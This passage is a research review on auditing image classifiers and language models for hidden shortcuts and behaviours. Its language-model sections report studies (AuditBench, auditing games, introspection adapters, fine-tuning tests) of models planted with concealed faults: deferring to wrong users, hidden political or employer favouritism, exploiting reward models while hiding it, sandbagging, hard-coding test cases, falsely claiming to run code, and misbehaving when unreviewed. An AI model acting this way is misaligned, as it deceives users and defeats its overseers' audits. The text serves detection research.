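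The auditor then turns to the errors. For a misclassified image with activations $a$, the gradient $\nabla_a L$ gives the direction in which the classifier's error $L$ grows fastest. A step the other way,

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L,$$

moves the activations towards the correct answer without altering any weights. The auditor calculates the amount of each concept before and after the step, and notes which concepts appear or disappear.

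A waterbird that the classifier missed still looks like a waterbird, so the image probably lacked water, and the step should add "water". A landbird that the classifier called a waterbird probably had water behind it, so the step should remove "water". A concept's bias score is the average of two numbers: the net share of missed waterbirds to which the step adds the concept, and the net share of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds from which the step removes it.

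Suppose "water" is active in 5 of 50 missed waterbirds before the step and in 40 after it, a change of 35/50 = 0.70. Among 20 landbirds that the classifier called waterbirds, it is active in 18 before and 6 after, a change of 12/20 = 0.60. The score is the average of the two, 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as suspect if it scores above 0.55. The auditor then looks at the patches that activate the concept most to see what it might be.

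This reasoning can fail on an individual image. If reeds hide most of a duck, the missing evidence is the duck itself, and the step may add "feathers". The score averages over many errors to reduce this problem, but it would still mislead if most of the errors were like this.

### Results of gradient probes

Vitry and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a cue agreed with the label 95% of the time in training. They trained ten networks per task. To check whether the flagged concepts mattered, they removed the flagged concepts from the activations and measured accuracy on the worst group again. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

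| Task and cue | Concepts flagged per network | Worst group before | After removing flagged concepts | After removing random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background | 4.3 | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond hair, sex | 3.2 | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

On the bird photographs, the flagged concepts showed plants for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Together with the control, this is strong evidence that the method found what the networks used. The evidence is weaker for hair colour, because the random removals varied widely between runs and no flagged concept had a correlation above 0.4 with sex. Most of the concepts showed parts of the face or hair, such as lips, eyebrows or long hair. SpRAy failed on the same cue, probably also because sex has no single location in a face.

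Methods that retrain the network with labels for the cue reach 87% to 93% accuracy on the worst group of birds, though they use a larger network. Naming the cue in advance still makes it much easier to repair a model.

In the third task, which used coloured digits, the flagged concepts matched the planted colours well, but removing them never raised accuracy on the worst group. In one set-up, that accuracy fell from 31.2% to 15.0%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concepts mixed colour with shape, so that removing one also removed the other. The method also never flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose colour was grey, possibly because the networks treated grey as the default.

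Vitry and colleagues also ran the method on networks trained on digits whose colour had nothing to do with the label. It should have flagged nothing but flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per network, depending on the images used for the audit. These concepts were almost unrelated to colour, and removing them made the networks worse. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have prevented the mistakes. But they chose the threshold of 0.55 using bird photographs in which they knew which pixels were background. An auditor with a new kind of image and no known cue could not choose a threshold this way.

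Gradient probes also need errors, so they share the main limitation of slice discovery. If the hospital tag is on every pre-puberty film and on no other, it causes no errors for the method to measure.

### Concept circuits

A third method analyses the connections between a network's features. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) applies it to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which exchanges information between patches, and an MLP step, which transforms each patch separately.

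Chen and colleagues trained an additional network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It turns each MLP's input into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then reproduces the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. Because so few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a wheel or a window. These features are the nodes of the *concept circuit*.

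An edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ measures how strongly $s$ promotes $t$. Its raw weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ is what $s$ writes to layer $l$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the pattern that activates $t$, and the sum covers the layers between them. Features that are hardly ever active together can have a large raw weight by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the share of cases in which both are active.

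An experiment on 50 ImageNet classes tested whether the edges reflect what the network uses. For each class, the ten features with the largest weights were replaced by their average values. Accuracy fell from 70% to 44% in a transformer trained on ImageNet and from 60% to 22% in CLIP. Replacing ten random features left accuracy at 66% in both. Choosing features by raw weight, without the correction for joint activity, had a smaller effect, so the correction is useful.

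The search for shortcuts has two steps:

1. Find the feature $t$ that contributes most to the class's score.
2. In a collection of images of the class, count how often each earlier feature is active in the same image as $t$. Flag the features that have a large edge weight but are rarely active with $t$.

If the network relies on a feature that seldom accompanies the class, it probably learned a quirk of its training data. A feature that often accompanies the class counts as "causal" if its weight is large, and as "non-discriminative" (shared by many classes) if its weight is small.

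Chen and colleagues show results for two classes. The search flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had identified as shortcuts in ImageNet models. These examples show that the rule can work, but they don't establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues also don't compare the search with another method.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues sorted bird photographs by background, extracted a circuit from each group, and disabled the features that the two circuits did not share. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for SpLiCE and 53% for a sparse autoencoder, which finds features in one layer at a time. But sorting the photographs required knowing the cue, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find one. The results also leave out landbirds on water,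 so they don't show whether the network recognised birds better or answered "waterbird" more often.

The transcoder imitates only the MLPs, so a shortcut that works mainly through attention may not appear in the circuit. Someone also has to look at the images that activate each flagged feature and decide what the feature represents.

### Knowledge the searches bring with them

Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, that aims to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. None of these three methods requires anyone to name the cue. But Lin and colleagues used a counterexample to show that data and labels alone are not enough to tell spurious features from dependable ones, so each method needs some other source of information to do so.

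| Method | What it treats as a sign of a shortcut | Where the extra knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| BEE | a phrase close to the class that does not name it | captions, a language model, WordNet and CLIP |
| Gradient probes | a concept that correcting an error adds or removes | labelled images that break the correlation |
| Concept circuits | a strong connection to something rare in the class | images of the class that the auditor takes to be unbiased |

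BEE can find only what its image captions include, which is a small restriction for everyday photographs. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework that also relies on captions, extracted "water", "ocean" and "trees" from the bird photographs without labels for the birds or the backgrounds. On photographs of jewellery and happy faces, its results were broadly similar with three different captioning models. But a captioning model trained on everyday photographs may caption every hand X-ray "an X-ray of a hand" and leave out the tag. Păduraru and colleagues add that the foundation model's representation can lose fine visual details, in which case BEE cannot detect them even if the right phrase is available.

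BEE also uses a general sense of what belongs to a class instead of the owners' intentions. WordNet can remove "pelican" from the candidates because a pelican is a kind of bird. But WordNet records the wrist as a part of the body, not as a kind of pre-puberty, so "wrist" would probably remain a candidate alongside the hospital tag, though radiologists use the wrist and ignore the tag. Similarly, for online comments, the filter left "troll" and "hate" among BEE's phrases for "offensive", though a moderator might reasonably want a model to use both.

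Concept circuits need a sample in which the shortcut is rare. Chen and colleagues combined images from ImageNet and two other photograph collections, LVIS and Visual Genome, to reduce the bias of any one source. But the model they searched was trained on ImageNet, and real-world correlations will appear in all three collections. Waterbirds are usually near water, so the rule could classify water as "causal". If an auditor has only the original hospital's films, the tag would be on every pre-puberty film in the sample, so it would count as causal too.

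The rule can also wrongly flag legitimate evidence that is rare. If a blue-white veil appears in only a few melanomas but strongly indicates the disease, a good model should give it a large weight, and the rule would flag it.

Gradient probes depend least on outside sources for their concepts, which come from the classifier's own activations. An auditor can identify these concepts by looking at patches, without a fixed vocabulary. However, the probes need correctly labeled images that break the correlation, and those labels contain knowledge of the task. BEE and concept circuits can work without such images because they get similar information from other models or datasets.

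These methods therefore work "without prior knowledge" only in the sense that nobody has to suspect a particular cue. They do best where general-purpose models and public photograph collections already contain the relevant knowledge, and most of the evidence comes from such data. Many of the cues in these tests were also known beforehand. The main exceptions are the ImageNet links that BEE found, including the firemen example.

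In a specialised field, an auditor could replace BEE's captions with phrases from people who handle the data, such as the technicians who stamp and scan the films. The auditor would also need a foundation model that represents X-rays well. BEE could then rank thousands of phrases against the weights at once, including many that nobody had reason to suspect. But a tag that the technicians forgot to mention would not appear in the results.

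## Searching language models for unknown biases and habits

An auditor can count a classifier's mistakes because it picks from a fixed list of answers, but a language model writes free text, and most requests have many acceptable replies. If someone asks for comments on a draft report and the model praises it, no label records whether the draft deserved the praise. Slice discovery therefore has no errors to group, and there is no single class score to trace back to a corner of an image. An auditor also can't list every possible fault in advance. A model might favour one country's interests, agree with users who are wrong or invent references, and it might do so only on one subject or only after several messages.

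Some of these faults are shortcuts, like the hospital tag. One model built for testing gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treats everyone else normally. The cue is the user's employer, so an auditor who suspected it could submit the same draft under two employers and compare the replies. Other faults, such as flattering every user, don't depend on a cue and are better described as habits. The owners may want either kind of behavior, such as constant praise from a writing tutor for young children.

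### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with known faults, much as other researchers plant tags in images to test methods for auditing image classifiers. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. These include deferring to users who are wrong, withholding information from users who might harm animals, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and expressing scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI.

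Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models, two with example conversations and two with documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, and this worked better in half of them.

The auditor is itself a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent, which means that it decides for itself what to do next. Each run goes like this:

1. The agent chats with the model under audit and can also use one extra tool.
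2. It continues until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), not counting the output of its tools.
3. It makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. Another language model checks whether any of the ten matches the planted behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues did this 16 times for every combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool. These runs cover only 14 behaviours, so the results are less certain than you might expect from the number of runs.

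### How often the agent succeeded

The table gives the results for plain chat and some of the 12 tools. "In batches" means that a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the outputs to the agent.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | plain chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | the model continues ordinary text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
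| User sampling, in batches | the model writes a message as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | the model continues a reply whose opening is already written | 51.6% |
| The same three, one input at a time | | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Preset scenarios | the agent reads reports of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

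The three best tools did no better than plain chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself, so the variety of inputs mattered a great deal. The tools' advantage was also mostly limited to models trained on documents. Batched text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of document-trained model. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations, since each of the four types has 14 models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour probably produces similar documents when it continues plain text, but an auditor can't count on this if the fault came from something else.

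The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the more effective training not to admit it. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a commercial model with an unintended fault, so neither figure predicts how well an ordinary audit would go.

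The best batched tools did better than tools that read the model's internals. On the easiest models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9%. On the models trained more effectively not to admit their behaviours, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. They could still help with particular behaviours. On the easiest model with the bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs with plain chat and 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Batched text completion and batched prefilling each succeeded 15 times there.

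User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic. When asked to write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work there. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped. This is the benchmark's clearest case of an open search finding a cue, because the agent's instructions didn't mention employers and the model produced the cue itself.

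### Preset scenarios and open questioning

The preset scenarios came from Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Petri turned 106 written scenarios into conversations of up to 15 turns and ran each scenario three times on every model. A language model then scored the conversations for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The agent could read the 50 highest-scoring conversations, in summary or in full, and could still chat with the model itself.

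Although this lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, the effect depended on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Runs that found it with plain chat | With preset scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Bias about animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

Deference can take several turns to appear, and Petri's conversations are long enough for that. But most of its scenarios concern sabotage in high-stakes situations, and Petri's designers did not intend them to cover every kind of fault. A set of scenarios works best on faults that resemble the ones its designers had in mind, and the same is true of a list of forbidden cues for an image classifier.

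The scenarios can't fully explain the drop on animal welfare, because the agent could still have asked the questions that worked so well in plain chat, and it mostly didn't. Runs that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as plain-chat runs, and half of the runs with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model tries to preserve itself. An auditor could avoid this by finishing an open investigation before looking at any preset results.

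### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can display good evidence without helping the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations.

One problem is that agents use the tools too little or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where unbatched text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, which made the tool pointless.

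Another is that misleading output wastes the agent's time. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these up instead of continuing its own questioning. As a result, it scored 11 points lower on the easiest models than it did with plain chat.

Agents also struggle to get from evidence to the right hypothesis. Some of the models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never tested for this cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy (an excessive readiness to please) and missed the planted behaviour.

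Evidence for a behaviour is much easier to recognise when the behaviour is already known. A test that only checks whether a tool's output points to the planted fault will therefore overstate how useful the tool is in a real search. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may narrow the gap, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

### Ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones

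A run counts as a success if at least one of its ten guesses is right, so a success rate of 58.0% could mean that only about 6% of the guesses were correct. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which guess to believe and would have to test all ten. A list of common complaints about chatbots, written without looking at the model, would presumably include flattery and deference, so it would succeed on some of the models too.

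Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show what the agent would report about a sound model. Some guesses counted as wrong may be right, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the habits Llama already had.

They found one fault that nobody had planted. They had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and note any behaviour other than the planted one. After finishing a reply, some models went on to write the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with the models trained more effectively against admissions. They traced the fault to an error in the training data, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. The success rates given here are from the corrected models. On 20 test prompts, the fault fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%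 in the worst-affected model.

The same search flagged other odd behaviours that the researchers could not reliably reproduce. These appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 further samples. An odd behaviour in a single transcript may be a rare accident of sampling, so an auditor should check whether it recurs before reporting it.

### The auditing game and trained self-reports

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game, in which teams look for an objective that a model has been trained to hide. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, a second model that scores replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Exploiting these errors is similar to taking a shortcut. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, a language model can raise its score by padding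 its answers instead of making them useful. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. A team also can't play again once it has learned the answer, so it is hard to compare tools this way. This is one reason for using agents. In another game in 2025, Taylor and colleagues used models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Ten detection methods failed to identify those models reliably.

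In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own behaviour. They gave hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 one known behaviour each, then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe the behaviour it learned. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model derived from Llama 3.3 and ask that model whether it does anything unusual.

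On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same test. The best tool on the corrected version of the benchmark scored 58.0%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, so the adapter may have little or no lead. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that such adapters tend to memorise the models they train on. Adding blends of those models to the training set raised by 4.7 percentage points the rate at which AuditBench models correctly described their behaviour.

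Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on models from both auditing games. On a replica of the model from the game by Marks and colleagues, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and only two without it. The answers never stated the objective behind the habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model, so an auditor would have had to work it out from what the 16 habits had in common.

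Of the replies from the two sandbagging models, 33.0% described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of replies from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The second figure is a false-alarm rate, which is rarely measured in this work. A single reply describing sandbagging therefore only about doubles the odds that a model sandbags, so an auditor would need to collect many replies and compare the rate with that of models that don't. The descriptions also didn't match the specific way the two models sandbag.

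The adapter is weaker on faults that were in the model from the start. In a test of two behaviours, models that acquired the behaviours after the adapter was trained described them in 22% and 26% of replies. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already present in the model used to train the adapter.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. An auditor who has both versions can use the earlier one as a reference model and look for what changed.

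Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with the models' internal activations. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's and averaged the result:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\Big).$$

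Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of passage $x_i$. Averaging should largely cancel out anything specific to one passage, leaving what the fine-tuning added regardless of the text. The auditor can translate $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the words it most resembles, or add an enlarged version to the model's activations and see what the model writes.

One of the models had been trained only on number sequences but had come to prefer cats. The difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the difference was added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a reply about a cosy cat coffee.

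Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and altered replies and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It could also send a limited number of questions to both versions of the model. A language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the topic or aim, and a 4 or more required specific details.

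| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These models were unusually easy to read because all their fine-tuning data concerned one narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in a tenth as much unrelated text, the traces became much weaker. When they mixed in an equal amount, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. This method would therefore probably miss a fault that a model learned from a small part of a large, varied dataset. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their benchmark may be easier than real audits for the same reason.

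Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared models by their replies alone, which an outside auditor can do without access to the weights. They sent 1,000 real user requests to both models. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped similar differences. The language model then turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers", and they dropped groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

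They checked each hypothesis on 500 new requests, using a language model as the judge. The judge saw both replies without knowing which model was supposed to show the behaviour, and decided which reply showed it more, or that neither did. The *frequency* $f$ is the share of requests on which it chose one of the replies. The *accuracy* is the share of those choices that matched the hypothesis. Earlier work had used a single score, roughly

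$$f \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

Reporting accuracy and frequency separately helps auditors notice rare but serious faults. One of the test models had trained on risky financial advice, and the method correctly identified that the model gave harmful or unethical advice. This hypothesis was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 requests. The hypothesis that the model gave shorter answers was 94.2% accurate and had a frequency of 82.6%. The single score is 0.73 for the shorter answers and 0.03 for the harmful advice, so an auditor who ranked the hypotheses by it would have put the harmful advice far down the list.

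Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which nobody had planted any differences to find. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and wrote mathematical notation about twice as often. Google had documented neither change. These habits are harmless, but the method found them in a commercial product without anyone suggesting what to look for.

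It failed on a model that assumed without justification that its user was a woman, as did a second method, which compared the features that the replies activated in a sparse autoencoder. Both correctly reported that the model wrote shorter and less detailed replies, but this was only a side effect of the fine-tuning. Few of the 1,000 requests gave the assumption a chance to affect the reply, and Kempf and colleagues found that none of the replies they had collected stated it. Requests about clothes or health might have revealed it, but an auditor would have to suspect something about gender to choose them.

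The accuracy score penalises wrong hypotheses but can't count the differences a method misses, while AuditBench counts missed behaviours but not wrong guesses. Comparing two versions also won't reveal an assumption that both models make, such as that the user is a woman.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor may suspect a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) proposed a test for this situation. Their idea is that a model which already has a behaviour in some circumstances needs less training to show it in all circumstances. The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few hundred obvious examples of the behaviour but lets only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights change. A language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in new replies, and the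 auditor divides that score by the one from training with all the weights:

$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_{100\%}}.$$

A high $R_p$ at a small $p$ suggests that the model already had the behaviour. To decide what counts as high, the auditor runs the same test on similar models believed not to have the behaviour, or trains the same model on unrelated behaviours.

Kane and colleagues first built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its replies, for example by failing to mention an obvious danger, and the other never did. Ten prompting methods produced the behaviour about equally often in both models. Training 5% of the weights made the faulty model show the behaviour more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. The choice of $p$ matters because neither model learns anything when too few weights are trained, and both learn the behaviour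 when all of them are.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples related to the planted behaviour but not identical to it. The seven models were smaller versions of the AuditBench models, and Kane and colleagues had chosen ones that showed their behaviour clearly.

They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Chowdhury and colleagues had searched prompts automatically and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Their search found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R_p$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but developers also train models hard against abuse and drug advice, so those two behaviours may take more training to bring out than a false claim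 in an otherwise normal answer about code. The five matched pairs don't have this problem, since both models in a pair learn the same behaviour.

Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The auditor also has to name each behaviour and supply examples of it, so the test can't find behaviours nobody has thought to look for. Each behaviour requires its own training runs, which took between 14 and 89 minutes each on one graphics processor in the experiments on the five pairs. A positive result doesn't reveal the behaviour's trigger either. The auditor would know that the model tends to leave out dangers, but not that it does so when nobody is reviewing its replies. They would still have to find that trigger before testing whether the model relies on it.

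## Confirming that the model relies on a suspected cue

A suspicion from a list or a search becomes a finding when an experiment shows that the model relies on the cue. Auditors have five main ways to run this experiment:

| Intervention | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Add the cue | the cue is enough to change some answers | the added cue looks unlike real ones |
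| Remove the cue | some answers depended on it | other evidence hides the reliance, or the removal leaves a visible gap |
| Generate a matched input | the same, for cues that nobody can paste in or cut out | the generator changes other features too |
| Suppress the concept direction | the answers use that part of the activations | the direction also carries legitimate evidence |
| Retrain on altered data | the data produced the behaviour | the retrained model is a different model |

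All five can change something besides the cue, so each needs a control with the same side effects. For example, an auditor who pastes a hospital tag onto X-rays can also paste a blank label of the same size and compare the results.

### Adding and removing

Adding a cue and removing it can give different results for the same model. Suppose a young child's X-ray carries the hospital tag. The model may be able to answer "pre-puberty" from the bones alone, in which case removing the tag doesn't change its answer. Adding the same tag to a teenager's X-ray could still change the answer, and the spurious score measures this effect. An auditor who only removes cues can therefore miss a shortcut.

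Another option is to keep the cue and remove the genuine evidence. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *RadEdit* with classifiers that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They suspected that one classifier relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Only 1% of the images in its dataset showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and the test set had just 16 such images. They created 628 more by using an image generator to edit the collapsed lung out of other X-rays.

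The generator had learned the same correlation between collapsed lungs and drains. When an earlier editing method removed the collapsed lung, it also removed the drain, which would have hidden the shortcut. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore marked one region for the generator to change and another for it to leave unchanged.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
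|---|---|---|
| Suspected of using drains | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Comparison | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The comparison classifier was trained on a different dataset and was also trained to outline drains. If the editing had left traces that confuse any classifier, this one should have done badly too. It lost 12 points, and poor edits may explain some of that, but they are unlikely to explain a loss of 75 points.

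### Edits that change more than the cue

Marking regions works for a drain, but not for an attribute like age or sex that affects the whole image. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a standard method for editing a medical finding in chest X-rays also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it made their faces older, because beards and age go together in photographs of men. If a classifier's answer changes after an edit like this, the auditor can't tell whether age or the patches caused it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reduces this problem by moving along one concept direction at a time. A method that moved straight towards a different answer changed hair colour, gender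 and make-up together.

Some edits change the model's answer without changing any recognisable feature. Delzer and Bender call these false counterfactual explanations because they don't show which concepts the model uses.

Auditors can check edited images in several ways. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used three tests:

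- An edit that requests no change should return the same image.
- Making a change and then reversing it should also return the original.
- Separate classifiers should detect the requested change and no others.

One method changed the direction from which X-rays appeared to have been taken. A classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of the edited images, but a classifier for fluid around the lungs agreed with the original label in only 72.6%. Some of those disagreements may be the fluid classifier's errors. Local edits can be more reliable. The editor in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) met its validity criteria on 93.5% of 2,400 requests, though all the X-rays came from one source.

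People can also check the images. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators judged whether each edit had changed the intended attribute correctly and preserved the others. This requires knowing which attributes affect each other, as *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) points out. For instance, an auditor who changes a child's sex in a hand X-ray has to decide whether the bones should change too, since girls' bones mature earlier.

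Rewriting a text causes similar problems. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when asked to change something else. To measure the resulting error, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and estimated how much an opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero.

One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. This comparison suggests that an opening vowel costs two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it began with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, because neither has typos. For a text $y$ that has the attribute, their estimate is

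$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ rewrites $y$ to have the attribute ($w = 1$) or lack it ($w = 0$).

As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. Their proof that the two-rewrite estimate is unbiased assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's. The first assumption would fail if GPT-4o lengthened replies to make them more helpful and shortened them to make them less helpful.

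### From link to reliance in UNMASK

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combined an open search of text data with a test of whether a classifier uses what the search finds. In their main task, the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that developers often adapt for classification.

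The search used 5,000 training examples:

1. GPT-4o reads the examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the hypothesis.
2. Software merges duplicates, and a second language model checks that the code matches the description.
3. Fisher's exact test measures whether each pattern is linked to each label by more than chance. The link also has to hold on examples set aside for this purpose, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. (The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.)
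4. Software groups patterns that occur together and keeps the ten that score best on strength, frequency and precision.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates left 395, checking the code left 301, and merging patterns that matched mostly the same examples left 172. The statistical tests and scoring then selected ten of these.

Ravuru and Srivastava then tested the classifiers. They first checked examples where the pattern was present but a different label was correct. Both classifiers gave the linked label more often there than when the pattern was absent, for all ten patterns. This could still have had other causes, so GPT-4o next rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and the second language model worked out the label without seeing the original one. For each example $x_j$ and its rewrite $x_j^{\text{cf}}$,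 they calculated the change in the classifier's probability for the linked label $y_k$:

$$\Delta p_j = p(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{cf}}) - p(y_k \mid x_j).$$

They counted reliance as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs. These are four of the ten:

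| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | both |
| Opposite absolute terms, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | neither |

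The strength of a link in the data was therefore a poor guide to reliance. But the last row is inconclusive, because that pattern had only 27 rewritten examples. BERT's average change on it was larger than on two patterns that passed. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time, at a threshold of 0.01, would take about 120 examples. An auditor should record a result like this as "not established" instead of clearing the cue.

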